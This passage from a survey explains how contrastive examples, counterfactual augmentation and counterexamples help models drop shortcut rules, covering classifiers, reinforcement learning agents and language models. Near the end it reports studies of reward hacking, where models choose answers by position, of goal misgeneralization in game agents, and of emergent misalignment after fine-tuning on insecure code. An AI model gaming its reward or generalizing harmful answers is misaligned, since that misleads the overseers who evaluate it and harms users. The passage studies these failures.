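The inference also fails if the learner is wrong about how the oracle chooses examples. Suppose the oracle returns 1111000000 because it is a nearby positive, but the learner believes it is the closest one. The learner will wrongly conclude that feature 4 is necessary. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) likewise warns that reasoning about a teacher's choices can lose its benefit when the teacher does not behave as assumed.

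In *Learning Half-Spaces from Perturbed Contrastive Examples*, Ravari, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) studied contrasts that are only approximately the closest. They argue that exact contrasts can make learning trivial and are often unrealistic. In their version, the contrast can miss the ideal point by an amount that shrinks as the query gets closer to the boundary.

If this error shrinks fast enough, the number of queries needed to learn a threshold falls from order log(1/ε) to order log log(1/ε). For example, suppose refunds are scaled from 0 to 1 and the contrast can miss by up to a quarter of the squared distance between the query and the limit. By Ravari and colleagues' formula, the assistant then needs two queries to get within $10 of the limit, two to get within $1 and three to get within a cent. With labels alone, it needs 6, 9 and 16. Contrasts can therefore be useful without being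 perfect, but for a threshold the learner still has to know how accurate they are.

### When the closest contrast reveals nothing

A small difference between two examples is useful only if it concerns something the learner does not yet know. Mansouri and colleagues show this by adding an eleventh feature that reverses the label whenever it is present. The closest contrast to any example is now the same example with the eleventh feature flipped. The learner already knows what that feature does, so the contrast adds no information and the learner again needs ten queries.

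Something similar could happen with the CSV assistant from earlier. Adding "don't use any tools" to a request for a chart is a small edit that turns a positive example into a negative one, but it teaches the assistant nothing about the difference between analysing a file and converting it.

The other examples do not need an artificial switch. Suppose a concept accepts an input if an odd number of certain features are present. Flipping any one of those features changes the label, so the oracle can flip the same one every time and never reveal the others. With ten features, the learner still needs at least nine queries.

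Ordered lists of conditions can be much harder to learn from near misses. One such rule accepts every input with feature 10, rejects the rest if they lack feature 9, and otherwise accepts only one of the 256 combinations of features 1 to 8. The oracle can build its contrasts by changing only features 9 and 10, so each query tests at most one combination, and the learner may need 255 queries to find the right one.

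### What carries over to neural networks

Developers usually train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error on labelled examples. Each adjustment depends on the inputs, their labels and the network's current outputs, but not on which other examples a teacher could have shown. A given example therefore produces the same adjustment whether a teacher chose it carefully or drew it at random. Standard training cannot produce the one-query results because they depend on reasoning about the teacher's choice.

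Developers can recover some of this information by turning it into labels. Mansouri and colleagues note that if a contrast is the closest example with the opposite label, everything closer to the query must share the query's label. In the ten-feature case, the closest positive to 0000000000 has three features, so all 56 inputs with two or fewer features must be negative, including the three near misses that the teacher used.

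The four-example result is not guaranteed to hold for a neural network either, because a network is not limited to rules about necessary features. The four examples also fit the rule "at least three features are present", since the positive has three and each near miss has two. That rule accepts 968 of the 1,024 possible inputs, while the target accepts only 128. A negative with many features but without feature 1, such as 0111111111, would expose the error.

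When several rules fit a small set of examples, a network therefore learns the one its training favours. Liu and Zhu worked this out for some simple learners, including support vector machines and logistic regression, which is in effect a network with a single unit. Two examples can teach either learner a flat boundary in any number of dimensions. Given one positive and one negative example, a support vector machine puts the boundary halfway between them, at right angles to the line joining them.

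For such a learner, the two examples do not need to be close together. Refunds of $320 and $520 would teach it the $420 limit as well as $419 and $421 would. But the teacher has to place the distant pair symmetrically around the limit, whereas a close pair keeps the error small wherever the limit falls between them. The four ten-feature examples would also teach a support vector machine the target exactly, if it separates them. It would give equal weight to the first three features and none to features 4 to 10, which never vary in these examples. It is much harder to predict which rules a deep network will favour, so these counts do not apply to it directly.

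Gradient descent also changes a network gradually, while the teaching dimension assumes that one contradictory example eliminates a rule for good. Singla, Bogunovic and colleagues (2014), in *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify*, found that this assumption can be unreliable when the learners are people. In their model, a contradiction only makes a rule less likely, by an amount that depends on how confidently the rule gave the wrong answer. A rule that was barely wrong loses about half its weight, so it takes ten such examples to reduce its weight a thousandfold, while two confident mistakes can be enough. If neural networks behave similarly, the most useful near misses are those that a wrong rule confidently accepts, as the file rule accepts "Convert sales.csv to JSON".

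Large language models can also learn from examples in a prompt, without any change to their weights, but they may make mistakes when they check a rule against an example. Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo (2026) found such mistakes in GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, in *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors*. They first measured how reliably the model could tell whether 5, 7, 11, 13 or 17 divides a given number. They then gave it a number divisible by only one of the five and asked which one. The model was wrong less than 10% of the time on numbers it could check reliably. On other numbers, it was often wrong more than half the time.

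Telle and colleagues also tried pairs of one positive and one negative. For instance, a positive of 35 leaves 5 and 7 as possible divisors, and a negative of 14 rules out 7. The model made more errors with these pairs, which require more reasoning, but it again tended to make fewer when it could check the numbers reliably. A teacher may therefore do better with examples the model can check than with those that would eliminate the most rules for a perfect reasoner. Telle and colleagues used a weak model with minimal reasoning because stronger models checked these divisions almost perfectly.

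## Does editing an example until its label flips teach the right concept?

*Counterfactual augmentation* pairs each training example with an added copy, edited to have the opposite label. Whatever the edit leaves unchanged then appears with both labels, so it should stop predicting either one. In principle, this prevents a model from relying even on shortcuts that nobody has noticed.

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) hired crowd workers to edit examples. They told the workers to make each text fit a different label, keep it coherent, and make no unnecessary changes.

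For the first task, workers rewrote about 2,500 film reviews from IMDb. One reviewer described "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and gave the film 3 stars. A worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and the rating to 8 stars. Other workers inserted "supposed to be" before "fantastic", or put sarcastic quotation marks around "realistic". Two workers edited each review, and they often chose different words to change. On average, both changed only about a quarter of the positions that at least one of them changed.

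The second task used sentence pairs from SNLI, which a model has to label as entailment, contradiction or neither. The workers edited only the first sentence (the premise) or only the second (the hypothesis). For example, given a premise about an older man with glasses, one worker changed the hypothesis "The man has no glasses" to "The man wears glasses", which turned a contradiction into an entailment. The workers edited each sentence towards each of the two other labels, so each original pair produced four edited ones.

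### Results at equal training-set size

The table shows the accuracy of two models on original and edited film reviews. The support vector machine (SVM) uses only the words in a review and how often they occur. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, had already learned from a large body of text.

| Training reviews | SVM, original | SVM, edited | BERT, original | BERT, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
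| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 1,700 original and 1,700 edited | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 19,000 original | 87.8 | 60.9 | 93.2 | 88.3 |

Comparing the third and fourth rows measures sample efficiency, since both training sets contain 3,400 reviews. The first row's training set is half that size, so comparing against it would mix the effect of the edits with the effect of more data. At equal size, including edited reviews lowered each model's accuracy on original reviews by less than two points, but raised accuracy on edited reviews by 33 points for the SVM and nine for BERT. More original data was a poor substitute for the edits, since the SVM reached only 61% on edited reviews even after training on 19,000 original ones.

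The SVM's weights suggest why. After training on original reviews, it treated "horror" as a sign of a bad review and "romantic" as a sign of a good one. The workers had no reason to edit these words, so the words appeared with both labels in the combined data and lost most of their weight.

However, the same workers edited the training and test reviews under the same instructions, so a model could have learned the workers' habits. BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77% of the time. Text from other sources is a fairer test. Kaushik and colleagues tested five types of model on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets. In 14 of 15 comparisons, training on original and edited reviews together gave better results than training on the same number of originals. BERT gained between 3.6 and 5.1 points.

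The inference results were less one-sided. BERT trained on a mix of 8,300 original and edited pairs scored 73.5% on SNLI's own test pairs, compared with 77.8% when trained on 8,300 original pairs. On test pairs with edited premises, the mixed set gave 64.6% and the original pairs 44.6%, while the full SNLI training set of about 500,000 pairs gave only 54.3%. The edits also reduced a well-known fault in SNLI, where a model can often guess the label without reading the premise. A model that saw only hypotheses was right 60% of the time with 8,300 original pairs, but 44% with the combined data, where the same hypothesis occurs with different labels.

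### Why edits should mark the features that matter

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, gave a causal explanation. Suppose a review's label is determined by the amount of praise in it, not the amount of romance in the film, but praise and romance are correlated because something else affects both. A linear model that measured praise perfectly would give romance no weight, but if it measures praise with error, romance helps it estimate how much praise there really was.

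In a simple case, praise and romance each equal a shared cause plus independent noise, the label score equals praise plus noise, and every source of variation has a variance of 1. With perfect measurement, the model's weights are 1 for praise and 0 for romance. If praise is measured with an error of variance 1, the weights become 0.6 and 0.2. As the error variance grows, they approach 0 and 0.5, so in the limit the model relies only on romance, the shortcut.

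Neural networks don't measure praise perfectly either, because they learn to represent meaning from limited data. But when an editor turns praise into criticism and leaves the romance alone, romance no longer predicts the praise or the label. Its weight then falls to zero, however badly the model measures praise.

This argument can be tested without training on any edited copies. If the words that workers chose to edit are the ones that determine the label, replacing them with random words should push a model towards shortcuts and reduce its accuracy most on text from new sources. Replacing the other words should do much less harm there, and might even help. The table shows how much accuracy changed when the researchers replaced all the words of one type in the IMDb training reviews.

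| Words replaced | SVM, IMDb | SVM, Yelp | BERT, IMDb | BERT, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those that workers edited | −11 | −28.7 | −18.4 | −31.4 |
| All the others | −10 | +1.5 | −16.1 | −13.6 |

The SVM results fit the prediction well. Both types of word were about equally useful on IMDb, but only the edited ones helped on Yelp. The BERT results fit less well. BERT lost accuracy on Yelp either way, though less than half as much when the edited words were kept. The pattern did not appear when an algorithm chose the important words by how much they influenced a model.

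In the same follow-up, Kaushik and colleagues compared the workers' edits with edits by four programs that automatically flipped a review's sentiment. They tested four types of classifier on data from three outside sources, this time with equal numbers of positive and negative examples. Training with human edits worked better than training with the same amount of original data in all 12 comparisons, while training with automatic edits did so in only eight of 48. Flipping the sentiment was therefore not enough by itself to improve results reliably, at least with the programs of 2020.

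### No gain over ordinary data on a new source

For inference, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) ran the fair test on a new source in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with more pretraining, on the 8,300 original and edited pairs, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, or on only the 1,700 originals. They then tested it on MNLI, a dataset for the same task that draws on ten varied sources of text, whereas SNLI's premises all describe scenes.

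Adding the edited pairs to the 1,700 originals raised accuracy, but training on 8,300 ordinary pairs worked just as well, so the edits helped about as much as other new examples would have. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal had already found something similar for yes/no reading questions.

Part of the reason may be that an edited copy repeats most of its original, so it adds little new language. Huang and colleagues counted 60,200 distinct four-word sequences in the ordinary training set and 42,500 in the edited one. A contrast pair isolates one difference by keeping everything else the same, which is a disadvantage when the model still has much to learn about everything else.

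### How edits can hide valid features

The causal argument assumes that the editors change every feature that determines the label. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) shows that when they don't, a model can learn to ignore the features they left unchanged. For example, the premise that a lady's two children are eating a pizza entails the hypothesis that the two children are eating something. An editor can turn this entailment into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". But if every editor changes the verb, the number of children stays the same while the label flips, so the edits give the model no more reason to use the number than to use a shortcut.

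Joshi and He formalized this using a linear model with unlimited training data. Each label is +1 or −1, and each feature equals the label times some strength, plus random noise with a variance of 1. *Valid* features keep this relationship in new data, but a shortcut may not. Suppose there are four valid features, each with a strength of 0.5, and one shortcut with a strength of 1. The shortcut is then as informative as the other four combined.

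Without edited examples, the model gives each of the four valid features a weight of 0.17 and the shortcut 0.33. If editors flip labels by changing only the first valid feature, the model gives that feature a weight of 0.40 and everything else zero. It stops using the shortcut, as intended, but it also stops using the other three valid features. The next table shows the resulting accuracy on three kinds of new data.

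| Valid features edited | Shortcut still works | Shortcut is uninformative | Shortcut is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no augmentation) | 92% | 76% | 50% |
| One | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| Two | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| Three | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| All four | 84% | 84% | 84% |

If the shortcut becomes uninformative, editing one feature is worse than editing none, and editing two only breaks even. Joshi and He measured error by the average squared gap between a model's output and that of an ideal model that uses all the valid features and no shortcut. On that measure too, the error rises from 0.167 without edits to 0.30 with one feature edited, and augmentation starts to help once the edited features carry more than half of the valid signal. (Joshi and He put this threshold at about 77%, but their proof leaves out the correlation between the edited and unedited features.)

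To look for the effect in real data, they also sorted the SNLI edits by type and trained RoBERTa on 1,400 pairs at a time, half originals and half edits of a single type. The baseline was trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs. The table gives the average accuracy over five random samples, with the matching type of edit in bold.

| Training data | Replaced words | Insertions | Replaced phrases | Changed quantities | Negation |
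|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.1 | 71.4 | 73.8 | 69.1 | 66.8 |
| Replaced words | **81.8** | 74.0 | 74.9 | 72.4 | 68.8 |
| Insertions | 71.1 | **79.0** | 71.7 | 68.2 | 57.8 |
| Replaced phrases | 77.2 | 76.6 | **75.4** | 70.8 | 67.3 |

Training on insertions, such as adding "tall" before "man", caused the predicted harm. The model gained almost eight points on other insertions but lost nine on negation, although the negation test has only 80 examples. Training on replaced words or phrases did not cause this harm and helped at least slightly on every type of edit. Replaced words also seemed to do harm in Joshi and He's main experiment, but that experiment used a single sample of ordinary pairs, which probably contributed to the result. Replaced phrases may have transferred well because the category is broad and overlaps with several others.

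On MNLI, the edited data beat the same number of ordinary pairs only when there were fewer than about 2,000 examples. Compared with ordinary data, the edited data raised BERT's score from 59.7% to 60.2% but lowered the score of RoBERTa, a better-pretrained model, from 73.8% to 70.0%. Perhaps RoBERTa had already learned to use the features that the edits highlighted, and it lost more from the reduced variety.

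### How edits can strengthen a shortcut

Editors tend to make the same kinds of changes, and a model can learn these as shortcuts. For example, the easiest way to make one sentence contradict another is often to insert "not". In SNLI, hypotheses with a negation word were already mostly contradictions, and Joshi and He found that the edits made this imbalance worse.

Huang and colleagues tested RoBERTa on pairs with the phrase "and false is not true" added to every hypothesis, which doesn't change whether the hypothesis follows. RoBERTa did worse after training on the edited data than after training on either ordinary set. One of those sets was the 1,700 originals alone, so adding the edits to them lowered performance. In Joshi and He's version of the comparison, accuracy was 49.6% with edits and 57.5% without. On natural MNLI examples in which a negation word does not signal a contradiction,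 it was 55.7% with edits and 63.3% without.

These same edits had made it harder to guess labels from the hypothesis alone. They weakened that shortcut overall but strengthened one part of it, which an overall score would not have shown.

In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) found a related problem in detectors of sexism and hate speech. They trained BERT on either original posts or a mix of original and edited posts, then tested it on abusive and harmless posts that mention women or other social groups. One test used real tweets, and the other used HateCheck, a set of short cases written to expose weaknesses in hate-speech detectors.

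| Task and test | Harmless posts flagged, without → with edits | Abusive posts missed, without → with edits |
|---|---|---|
| Sexism, tweets | 16% → 37% | 64% → 33% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 32% → 49% | 57% → 41% |
| Hate speech, tweets | 36% → 43% | 44% → 24% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24% → 8% | 35% → 13% |

In three of the four rows, the detector trained with edits flagged more harmless posts. It also missed fewer abusive ones, so part of the change is that it flags more posts in general. Overall scores improved in every row. But the harmless posts it flagged include reports by people who have suffered abuse, and removing those posts harms the people the platform means to protect.

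Sen and colleagues traced much of the problem to edits that changed identity words. If an editor makes a sexist post harmless by removing the word "women", the detector learns from the pair that "women" made the post sexist. The word is relevant, since an attack on women usually mentions them, but it is far from enough to make a post sexist. The missing near miss is a harmless post that still mentions women.

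The exception in the last row supports this explanation. Many of the hate-speech edits changed words that express emotion, and the detector trained on them correctly accepted sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims", which the other detector had flagged. When an edit changes hating a group to adoring it, the group stays the same, so the detector has to learn from the attitude. In the hate-speech tests, a mixture of edit types also reduced false alarms without lowering the overall score.

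### Counterfactuals written by language models

Language models now write most counterfactuals. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) uses a typical prompt, which contains a premise, a hypothesis, a target label, and instructions to edit the premise as little as possible and leave the hypothesis alone. The crowd workers had almost the same task in 2019.

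Much of the recent evidence doesn't show whether such edits beat ordinary data. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) compares BERT trained on 500 examples with BERT trained on those examples plus their counterfactuals. *iFlip* (2026) reports gains in accuracy and robustness from a similar comparison. In both designs, the augmented model trains on up to twice as many examples, so any gain could come from the extra data. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) tests augmented models on human-written counterfactuals and finds that robustness generally improves across languages on SIB200, a topic-classification dataset. But such a test favours models trained on counterfactuals, as the 2019 results showed.

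A larger training set does not guarantee a gain either. In *Macro* (2026), adding counterfactuals that Google's Gemma 3 12B wrote from a plain prompt lowered accuracy on two classification datasets by 0.8% and 2.2%. Only counterfactuals from a model given extra training in writing them raised accuracy on both.

One weakness of automatic edits is that a model usually also decides whether the label has flipped. *Macro* labels each counterfactual with a model's own prediction, and *Truth or Twist?* uses other language models as judges. If the judge relies on a shortcut, it may accept an edit that changes only the shortcut, and the new example will then teach the error that augmentation is meant to remove.

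The clearest recent gain with training sets of equal size comes from *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations* (Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025). In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". One student trained on k labelled examples, and another trained on k/2 plus an edited copy of each that flipped the teacher's prediction. With k between 8 and 512, the student with edited copies generally did better on six datasets, using models from the DeBERTa-v3 and Qwen2.5 families. The largest gains came with 64 examples or fewer. On IMDb with eight examples, one distillation method gained more than ten points.

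Their theory explains why examples near the boundary are valuable. In logistic regression, an example to which the teacher assigns probability p provides information about the boundary in proportion to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.05 when p is 0.95, so an example on the boundary provides roughly as much information as five clear-cut ones, other things being equal. The student also learns the teacher's probability for each example, which is more informative than a yes/no label.

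But this result is about how well a student copies a teacher. The edits flip the teacher's prediction, which may differ from the true label, and a student that copies the teacher's boundary accurately will also copy its shortcuts. The experiment therefore supports the claim that near misses reduce the number of examples needed, but it doesn't show that they correct a wrong concept.

Results are still mixed overall, though the tools have changed. When training sets are the same size, edited examples help mainly if data are scarce, as Joshi and He found with crowdsourced edits. *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity* (2026) reports the same pattern for text augmentation by language models in general, though most of that augmentation does not flip labels. It helped slightly with up to about 1,000 training examples and did worse than older, simpler methods with several thousand. There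 is little evidence for current large models, and *COFFEQA* (2026) reports that counterfactual augmentation for fine-tuning them has received limited attention.

Large models still use shortcuts, and Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, tried to remove them without further training. Their method edits the *shortcut* and keeps the content that determines the label. Suppose a model has to tell surgeons' biographies from nurses', and 80% of the surgeons but 20% of the nurses in its training data were men. If a biography's content fits both jobs equally, the model will give "surgeon" a probability of 80% for a man and 20% for a woman. A second model writes a male and a female version of the biography, and the average of the first model's predictions for the two is 50%, whatever the person's gender.

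In tests of six language models on two text-classification benchmarks, this method often came close to the results of retraining on data in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label. It requires the developer to know what the shortcut is. Editors doing counterfactual augmentation don't need to know that, only what determines the label.

### Diversity, coverage and the test distribution

Joshi and He tested whether a greater variety of edits helps. They kept the training set at 1,400 pairs, started with insertions alone and added one type of edit at a time. Accuracy on MNLI rose with the number of types, and training on edited data with all the types led to higher accuracy than training on the same amount of ordinary data.

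Ordinary examples can also supply the features that the edits miss. When edits made up only 10% of 7,000 pairs, training on insertions no longer hurt accuracy on negation, which was 77.3% with or without them. But the gain on other insertions also shrank, from almost eight points to less than one.

Minimal edits may limit diversity, because editors who must change as little as possible tend to use the same few words. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) let a program make larger changes to film reviews, and these worked better in some tests than crowd workers' minimal edits. *PairCFR* (2024) kept the minimal pairs but added a term to the training objective that makes the model compare examples as well as classify them, so that it relies less on the edited words.

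The range of edits matters even for a concept as small as the CSV assistant's. If its developers always flip the label by changing "chart" to "convert", the assistant may learn to ignore the file type and accept requests to chart Excel workbooks.

Whether removing a shortcut helps depends on where the model will be used. In the linear example, the model trained without edits did best, at 92%, as long as the shortcut kept working. Kaushik and colleagues make the same point in their follow-up, using the example of a model that has learned a link between genre and sentiment from book reviews. The link will probably fail on reviews of kitchen appliances but may well hold for audiobooks, where a model that has unlearned it loses useful information.

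## How few counterexamples make a model drop the wrong rule?

Counterfactual augmentation is an imperfect test of what contrast adds, because each edited example repeats most of its original and reflects the editor's habits. In a more direct test, researchers start with training data that fit two rules equally well, the intended rule and a shortcut. They then replace a small share of the data with *counterexamples*, on which the two rules disagree. The amount of data stays the same and the remaining examples still fit both rules equally well, so if the model switches rules, the counterexamples are the likely reason.

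One counterexample is enough for a version-space learner, but a neural network has a weaker incentive to switch. Suppose developers train the CSV assistant on 10,000 requests, and the file rule fails on only 10 of them. An assistant that follows the file rule is still right 99.9% of the time. Training usually minimizes cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If the assistant uses only the file rule and is equally confident about every request, the lowest loss it can reach is

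**H(α) = −α ln α − (1 − α) ln(1 − α)**

where α is the share of counterexamples. The loss is 0.008 when α is 0.1%, 0.056 at 1% and 0.325 at 10%. Coin flipping would give 0.693. The combined rule could bring the loss close to zero, so these figures are the most that switching can gain. With few counterexamples the gain is tiny, and a network might obtain it by memorizing the ten exceptions. Whether it learns the intended rule instead depends on how hard that rule is to learn.

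### Grammar against surface features

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, built 20 tasks of this kind, each pairing a grammatical feature with a surface feature. In one, the intended rule was that the main verb ends in "-ing", and the shortcut was that the sentence contains "the". The sentences in the table are invented but follow the same design.

| Sentence | Main verb in "-ing" | Contains "the" | Label | Role |
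|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some boys who sang were washing the car | yes | yes | positive | ambiguous |
| Some boys who were singing washed a car | no | no | negative | ambiguous |
| Some boys who sang were washing a car | yes | no | positive | counterexample (hard positive) |
| Some boys who were singing washed the car | no | yes | negative | counterexample (near miss) |

They fine-tuned 13 versions of RoBERTa. Twelve had learned from between 1 million and 1 billion words, and the thirteenth, the public RoBERTa-base, from about 30 billion. Counterexamples made up 0, 10, 30 or 100 of every 10,000 training sentences. The test used only sentences for which the two rules give different answers, and these followed different templates from the training sentences, so memorizing the templates would not help.

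| Words of pretraining | Counterexamples at which grammar began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | the switch was incomplete even at 100 in 10,000 |
| 10 million or 100 million | between 30 and 100 |
| 1 billion | between 10 and 30 |
| about 30 billion | partway there with none |

When Warstadt and colleagues trained the models with little pretraining on a grammatical feature with no competing shortcut, most learned it almost perfectly. The analysis left out those that failed. Further pretraining mainly changed whether a model relied on the grammatical feature or the shortcut when both were available.

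The table combines 20 tasks that differed considerably. When the shortcut was sentence length, most models followed the grammatical rule without any counterexamples. They were much more likely to rely on capitalization. In a task where the grammatical rule concerned irregular past-tense verbs and the shortcut was whether every word was capitalized, RoBERTa-base needed 10 counterexamples, the models trained on 100 million or 1 billion words needed 100, and the models trained on 1 million words never adopted the grammatical rule.

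### Predicting how many a model needs

It would be useful to know in advance which shortcuts are harder to dislodge. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, proposed a measure based on how easily a model can extract each feature from its input. They trained a classifier to detect the feature, using more and more data, and counted how many bits it would take to transmit the correct labels to someone who already had the classifier's predictions. An easy feature takes few bits because the classifier quickly becomes accurate. They then divided the bits for the shortcut by the bits for the intended feature, so a high ratio means that the intended feature is comparatively easy to extract.

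All their counterexamples were near misses, meaning negative examples that had the shortcut but lacked the intended feature. In the simplest experiments, a small network read sequences of ten numbers, and the shortcut was that the sequence contained a 2. When the intended rule was that the sequence contained a 1, which is about as easy to detect, the network made no errors after training on 200 near misses among 200,000 examples. When the rule was instead that the first and last numbers matched, which required about a thousand times as many bits as the shortcut, the network still failed even when near misses made up a large part of the data.

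Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned language models to recognize grammatical sentences, again with 20 pairs of features. In one pair, every acceptable training sentence had a singular noun just before the verb. A near miss also had a singular noun there but was ungrammatical, as in "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman". Each training set had 2,000 sentences, of which between 0% and 50% were near misses. For each pair, the researchers recorded the smallest share of near misses at which the model became almost perfect.

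The easier the intended feature was relative to the shortcut, the fewer near misses the model needed. The rank correlation between relative ease and the number of near misses needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for Google's T5 and −0.50 for OpenAI's GPT-2, where −1 would mean the two orderings were exact opposites. When the intended feature was easier than the shortcut, models often learned it without any near misses.

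These are correlations, and Lovering and colleagues note that they did not show that ease of extraction causes the effect. Calculating the measure also requires a developer to know what the shortcut is and label examples of it, but the most troublesome shortcuts may be ones that nobody has noticed.

### Switching to another wrong rule

A model that drops one shortcut does not necessarily learn the intended rule. *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* (Jha, Lovering and Pavlick, 2020) used the same kind of number sequences but added hard positives as well as near misses, in varying proportions. Adding near misses made the network better at rejecting near misses but had no clear effect on whether it accepted hard positives. Adding hard positives made it better at accepting them and slightly worse at rejecting near misses. This is what we would expect if each type of example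 corrects the boundary in only one direction.

Adding a small number of hard positives could also do harm. At first the network apparently labelled a sequence positive if it contained a 2 and negative if it did not. As the researchers added up to about 2,000 hard positives to 200,000 examples, the network labelled more of them correctly, but its accuracy on ordinary negatives stayed level or fell. It seems to have become more likely to label any sequence without a 2 positive, which is still a rule about the same number. Accuracy rose on every type of example only when the researchers added more hard positives. A developer who tested the network only on hard positives would have seen steady improvement throughout.

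The number of near misses needed also varied widely in these experiments. For the rule about containing a 1, one near miss for every 10,000 examples with both features was enough. For the rule about two identical numbers side by side, even one near miss for every example with both features was not enough. The network stopped relying on the 2, but it did not reliably use the intended feature unless the data also contained many hard positives.

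### Moving the coin

The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards instead of labels. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game where a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only reward, and in the training levels it was always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "run to the right-hand end" earned the same reward.

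When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, because the agent kept its abilities but pursued the wrong goal. They then trained new agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. An agent that runs past the coin in such a level earns nothing, so the level is a counterexample to the wrong goal. Moving the coin in 2% of the levels (2,000 of the study's usual 100,000) greatly reduced the failure, and moving it in more levels helped further.

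Langosco and colleagues also estimated how often an agent would hit the coin by accident, by making the coin invisible. Even the agents that had never seen a moved coin missed the visible coin less often than the invisible one, so they had learned to value it slightly.

A maze experiment in the same study shows that counterexamples can be too mild to correct the wrong rule. A mouse trained to find cheese that was always in the top right corner learned to go to the corner. The researchers then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, and made the region larger step by step. The mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large, perhaps because a mouse heading for the corner often comes across cheese nearby. A small spread was enough in CoinRun, where Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that agents trained with coins spread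 over the rightmost 20% of each level could find coins anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues tested no shares between 0% and 2%, so the smallest share that works could be below 2%. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested shares from 0.001% to 10% in three similar games.

| Game | Intended goal | Wrong goal | Share at which ordinary training worked |
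|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | reach the cheese | reach the corner | about 10% |
| Keys and chests | open chests | collect keys | about 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | about 1% |

They also proved why rare counterexamples can fail. Suppose scores on every level lie between 0 and 1. An agent that pursues the wrong goal loses nothing on ordinary levels and at most 1 on each counterexample, so its average loss is at most α, the share of counterexamples. If training stops once the agent's average score is within ε of the best possible, and α is no larger than ε, training can end with the agent still pursuing the wrong goal.

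One remedy is to show the agent the counterexamples more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested training methods that replay levels with high *regret*, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible one. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so the methods replay those levels more often. With these methods, 1% counterexamples was enough in the corner game. But the methods have to estimate the best possible score. In the game with keys and chests, one of them did worse than ordinary training when it used a practical estimate instead of the true value.

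### Why no fixed number works

The number of counterexamples a model needs may depend on how much easier the wrong rule is for that model than the right one. If so, the number should differ between models on the same task, and Warstadt and colleagues found that it changed when they increased the amount of pretraining. It should also depend on which shortcut the same model has to drop, and it changed when they replaced sentence length with capitalization.

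The three games fit the same explanation, although Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not measure how easy each goal was to learn. A mouse can find a fixed corner without recognizing any object, but it has to recognize an object to find a dish or a piece of cheese. The corner is therefore probably easier to learn as a wrong goal than the dish, and ruling it out took about ten times as many counterexamples.

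Relative ease does not fully explain how many near misses a model needs. The correlations Lovering and colleagues found are well short of −1, and T5 needed more near misses than BERT, possibly because of how the researchers adapted it for classification. The experiments also leave unclear whether the share or the absolute number of near misses matters more, since none of them varied the size of the training set separately. A share of 0.1% was 10 sentences for Warstadt and colleagues, 2 sentences for Lovering and colleagues' language models and 200 sequences for their small network.

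Recent models have had far more pretraining than RoBERTa, so they should need fewer counterexamples to learn simple grammar, but ambiguous data can still mislead them. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes language models trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. The reward was accurate on every question, yet the models learned to choose an option by its position instead of its content. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) proposes making up for missing counterexamples by stating the intended rule in words and using that statement as an additional training signal.

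### Keeping harmful advice in one domain

*Emergent misalignment* is a harder case. Researchers found in 2025 that fine-tuning a chat model on harmful answers in one narrow area, such as insecure code, could make it give harmful answers on unrelated topics. The training data fit two rules, "behave badly in this area" and "behave badly". Good answers in other areas are counterexamples to the broad rule, so adding them should limit the bad behaviour to the original area.

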